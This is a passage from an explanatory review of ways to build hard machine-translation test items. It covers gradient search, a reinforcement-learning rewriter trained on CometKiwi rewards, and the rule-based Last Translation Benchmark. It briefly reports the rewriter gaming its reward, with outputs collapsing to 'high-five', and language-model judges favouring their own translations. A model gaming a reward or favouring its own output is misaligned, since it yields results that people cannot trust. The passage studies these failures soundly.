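D is the Sentinel-src score, and P is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is grammatical. c measures how similar a version is to the average of the current group, so the last term discourages the versions from becoming less alike.

The grammar term doesn't keep the text readable when the program may also insert fragments of words. In one run, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" turned into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The method's two-phase version then repairs the text with 40 more rounds of swaps that minimise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The repaired sentence was "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Its difficulty rating was 71%, up from 53% for the original, although it's hard to see what would trouble a translator.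 The second phase has no difficulty term, so it can make the text easy again. A simpler version, called direct, has one phase and allows only whole words.

| Version of the text | xCOMET | Perplexity | Grammaticality (1–5) | Plausibility (1–5) | Translation quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 69 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 62 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Language model swaps two words | 0.86 | 119 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
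| Gradient, direct | 0.86 | 225 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Gradient, two-phase | 0.82 | 69 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The last three columns are human ratings, based on 25 original texts. The two-phase texts are as fluent as the originals by perplexity, but readers rated them much less grammatical. The search and the evaluation used the same language model to compute perplexity, so the search probably favored texts that score well on that particular model. Grammaticality fell by 1.6 points and translation quality by only 0.4, with overlapping 95% intervals for translation quality, so the evidence that the method damaged the English is stronger than the evidence that it made the texts harder to translate.

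An experiment in Kalikman and colleagues' appendix also weakens the xCOMET result. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two-phase method lowered the average xCOMET score over five languages from 0.95 to 0.84, but replacing words at random with common ones lowered it further, to 0.81. Strange text can therefore easily cause a large drop on a metric, so the drop alone isn't evidence that a test item is useful.

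The search uses no translation system, so it had not been tuned to any of the systems later tested on the texts. The xCOMET score fell by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.09 for TranslateGemma and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the added difficulty transferred fairly evenly. Vocabulary stayed about as varied, with distinct words making up 60% of all words, compared with 59% in the originals. The method took a lot of compute, about 204 GPU-hours for two sets of 350 texts, nearly all of it for the second phase and its 72-billion-parameter model.

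### Training a model to write hard texts

MT-breaker and the gradient search start afresh with every text. Zogaj and colleagues instead train a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite any English text into a harder one in a single step. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely:

1. The model receives a text from WMT25 and writes several harder versions.
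2. Two small translation systems, NLLB and Helsinki, translate the original and the rewrites into Italian.
3. CometKiwi, a reference-free metric, scores the translations.
4. Each rewrite earns a reward for lowering the quality score and for keeping the length, the approximate meaning and correct grammar.
5. Training makes rewrites with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

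If Q(x) is the quality score for the original and Q(y) the score for the rewrite, the difficulty reward is

r = 5 × (Q(x) − Q(y)), limited to the range from −2 to 2

A rewrite that lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.50 therefore earns 1. The total reward adds the other parts with smaller weights, from 0.2 to 0.8. Training then compares each rewrite with the others of the same text by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, total rewards of 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1. The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) after this comparison.

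On WMT25, the average CometKiwi score fell from 0.63 to 0.48. The same model without the training, given the same instructions, left it at 0.64. On WMT24, which was not in the training data, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

WMT25 also allows an indirect comparison with selection, because its organisers chose many of its texts for difficulty. The unedited WMT25 texts score 0.11 lower than the unedited WMT24 texts, while rewriting the WMT24 texts lowered their score by 0.20. The WMT25 texts are more than twice as long, so it's unclear how much of the 0.11 comes from selection. More usefully, rewriting the WMT25 texts still lowered their score by 0.15, so a test-maker could combine selection and rewriting.

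Training has to stop before the output collapses. After 2,000 steps, a sentence about Guinness losing its cool became "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked." After 3,000 steps, the model only repeated "high-five", even though it was rewarded for keeping the meaning, and its quality scores were even lower. Zogaj and colleagues kept the model from step 2,000, when its rewrites still covered 400 topics, compared with 403 in the originals.

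Of the three generators, this one has the best evidence from human raters. Ten native German speakers rated the original and rewritten versions of 50 texts, along with NLLB's translations, from 1 to 100. Translation quality fell from 56.5 for the originals to 41.3 for the rewrites, while naturalness fell from 67.1 to 60.0 and grammaticality from 69.8 to 67.1. German was not a training language, so the difficulty carried over from Italian. A prompted Llama model had rated the rewrites as more natural than the originals, which is another reason to be wary of automatic naturalness scores like those for MT-breaker.

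Rewrites made to be hard for one translation system seem to be hard for others too, though only small systems were tested. A rewriter trained against Helsinki alone lowered NLLB's score from 0.63 to 0.55, almost as far as one trained against NLLB itself (0.54). Nobody has reported how a leading language model scores on the rewrites.

Zogaj and colleagues also trained a rewriter with Sentinel's score as the difficulty reward. Sentinel rated its texts as much harder, but the CometKiwi score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. This seems to be a reason not to optimise an estimator directly, as the gradient method does. It may not apply to Sentinel-src, though, because the paper lists the checkpoint sentinel-ref-mqm, which appears to be a related model built to score reference translations.

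### The Last Translation Benchmark

People wrote the items in the Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar and colleagues released in September 2026. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Text examples make up 95% of the benchmark and average 20 words, and the rest are images, audio or video. As on Dynabench, writers get immediate feedback from existing models.

A contributor enters a text and a correct human translation, and the platform shows translations by up to ten systems. The contributor looks for errors in these and writes one or more verification rules, each describing one thing a translation must get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro then marks every translation pass or fail on each rule. The contributor may submit the example if the human translation passes all the rules and no more than two of the ten systems do. Another contributor fluent in the languages reviews it and can return it if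 the text is unfair or the errors are trivial.

One Italian example is "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" Most systems translated this as "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. The rule for this example is that "formaggio" must stay in Italian. A checker with this rule needs much less skill than the translator, because the rule identifies the one word that matters. A judge without the rule might approve the bad translation for the same reason the system produced it.

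The main results cover 911 text examples, which Zouhar and colleagues selected from the full set for high difficulty, varied outputs and a balance of languages. The first three columns of scores are automatic and the last two are human ratings of a smaller sample, so scores can be safely compared only within a column.

| Translator | Passes all rules | Judge without rules | MetricX, reference-free | Human rating without rules | Human rating with rules |
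|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.8% | 81.8 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 87.3 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 89.7 | 81.9 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.7% | 91.6 | 82.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 66.0 | 82.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Qwen 3.7 Plus was both the checker in the first column and the judge in the second. With the rules, it passed nearly all the human translations but fewer than half of any system's. Without the rules, it rated its own translations highest and the human ones below those of all three leading systems in the table. All six language-model judges rated Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translators. Reference-free MetricX did even worse, rating Google Translate above every other entry in the table. If the hardest part of a text is also the part that metrics miss, metric-guided selection and generation will both pass over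 some of the best test items.

The rules make the ranking of systems depend less on the choice of checker. Rankings by different rule checkers agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for judges without rules and 0.35 for standard metrics. The rule-based ranking matched the human one in 20 of 21 pairs of translators, though this is a small sample. Rules also reduced most models' tendency to favor their own output. For Gemma 4, this self-preference fell from 27.7% to 9.0%, where zero means no bias.

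### What the 42% and the 99% mean

The human pass rate is close to 100% by design. An example could enter the benchmark only if its human translation passed, and the same person wrote both the translation and the rules. A different translator would probably score lower. Two of the six checkers, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, passed only 91% and 90% of the human translations, so either some of the translations have faults or weaker checkers make mistakes.

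To test the human translations independently, 22 annotators rated a sample of 317 examples from 19 language pairs. Before they saw the rules, they rated the human translations 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. After they saw the rules, the difference grew to 22.7 points. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and contributors may disagree about which problems matter. Annotators may also have missed errors until someone pointed them out, or lowered scores just to follow the rules. The study can't distinguish these explanations. Because fluent readers at first rated Gemini's translations nearly as high as the human ones, the gap between 42% and 99% shouldn't be read as a gap in overall quality.

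Language models seem to fail mostly because they overlook a problem, rather than because they can't solve it. When they received the rules along with the text, their average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, partly because some rules give the answer away. When they had to write their own rules first, it reached only 13.0%. This suggests that models seldom recognise what makes these texts difficult, which would probably make it hard for them to generate similar items. Zouhar and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that reviewers usually rejected examples written by language models as too generic.

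Contributors saw the output of ten of the 29 models tested and tried to write items that those ten would fail. The items were also hard for the other 19 models, of which the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 19.4% and the weakest passed 0.9%. But the comparison can't show how much being targeted lowered the ten models' scores, because most of the 19 are small, older or specialised for translation, and none was expected to beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. Measuring that effect would require a new model about as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro whose output no contributor had seen.

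Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of the quality a typical user gets. Contributors with ten accepted examples became co-authors, and some wrote puzzles. One puzzle asks for a German translation of "Thr r nl 4 lft." that also has no vowels. The rules cover only the problem the writer had in mind, so a translation can pass them and still contain other errors.

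The mix of languages is uneven despite the count of 109, since 73% of the examples are translations into English and only 13% don't involve English at all. The kinds of difficulty are more varied. Automatic labelling found metaphors in 1,082 examples, cultural references in 986 and words with several meanings in 946, and some examples had more than one of these.

Some examples can be reused for other languages. Zouhar and colleagues had a language model adapt 100 of them to five new target languages. Automatic checks kept 48% of the adaptations, and people accepted 64% of those, or about 31% overall. Examples that relied on idioms in the source language usually carried over, because a system that misunderstands a Hindi idiom will mistranslate it into Czech as well as English. However, a rule about grammatical gender is useless for Chinese because Chinese doesn't have grammatical gender.

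### Selecting, generating and writing compared

| | Reported cost | Naturalness | Variety | Transfer to other models | How outputs are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting with Sentinel-src-24 | About 4 GPU-hours of training, no figure per item | Real texts, no score | No comparable figure | Average tau of 0.182 with human ratings of each system | Raters or metrics |
| MT-breaker from a seed | None | 83 of 100, originals 93 (automatic) | 262 topics, originals 247 | Drop of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 11.9 for the target | Raters or metrics |
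| Gradient, two-phase | 204 GPU-hours for 700 texts, including the direct version | Plausibility 2.8 of 5, originals 4.4 (human) | 60% different words, originals 59% | xCOMET down 0.09 to 0.13 on three systems | Raters or metrics |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 60 of 100, originals 67 (human) | 400 topics, originals 403 | Nearly complete between two small systems | Raters or metrics |
| Last Translation Benchmark | $0.12 per item in model fees | Reviewers check, no score | 109 languages | 19 unseen models pass 0.9% to 19.4% | Handwritten rules |

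The clearest advantage of writing items, shown in the last column, is that the writer knows what should go wrong and can state it in a rule, while an estimator or a generator supplies a text with no explanation. But a test-maker could also select real texts, then have people read the failed translations and write rules for those. This would keep the texts authentic and make the results easier to check, though nobody has reported a test built this way.

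The $0.12 per example understates the cost of writing because it covers only the fees for translating and checking, about $415 for the whole benchmark. Contributors made ten attempts for each valid example, and a second person reviewed it. If that took half an hour of paid work at $30 an hour, each example would cost another $15. Zouhar and colleagues offered co-authorship instead of pay, which attracted 307 contributors, but a company building a private test couldn't count on recruiting people this way.
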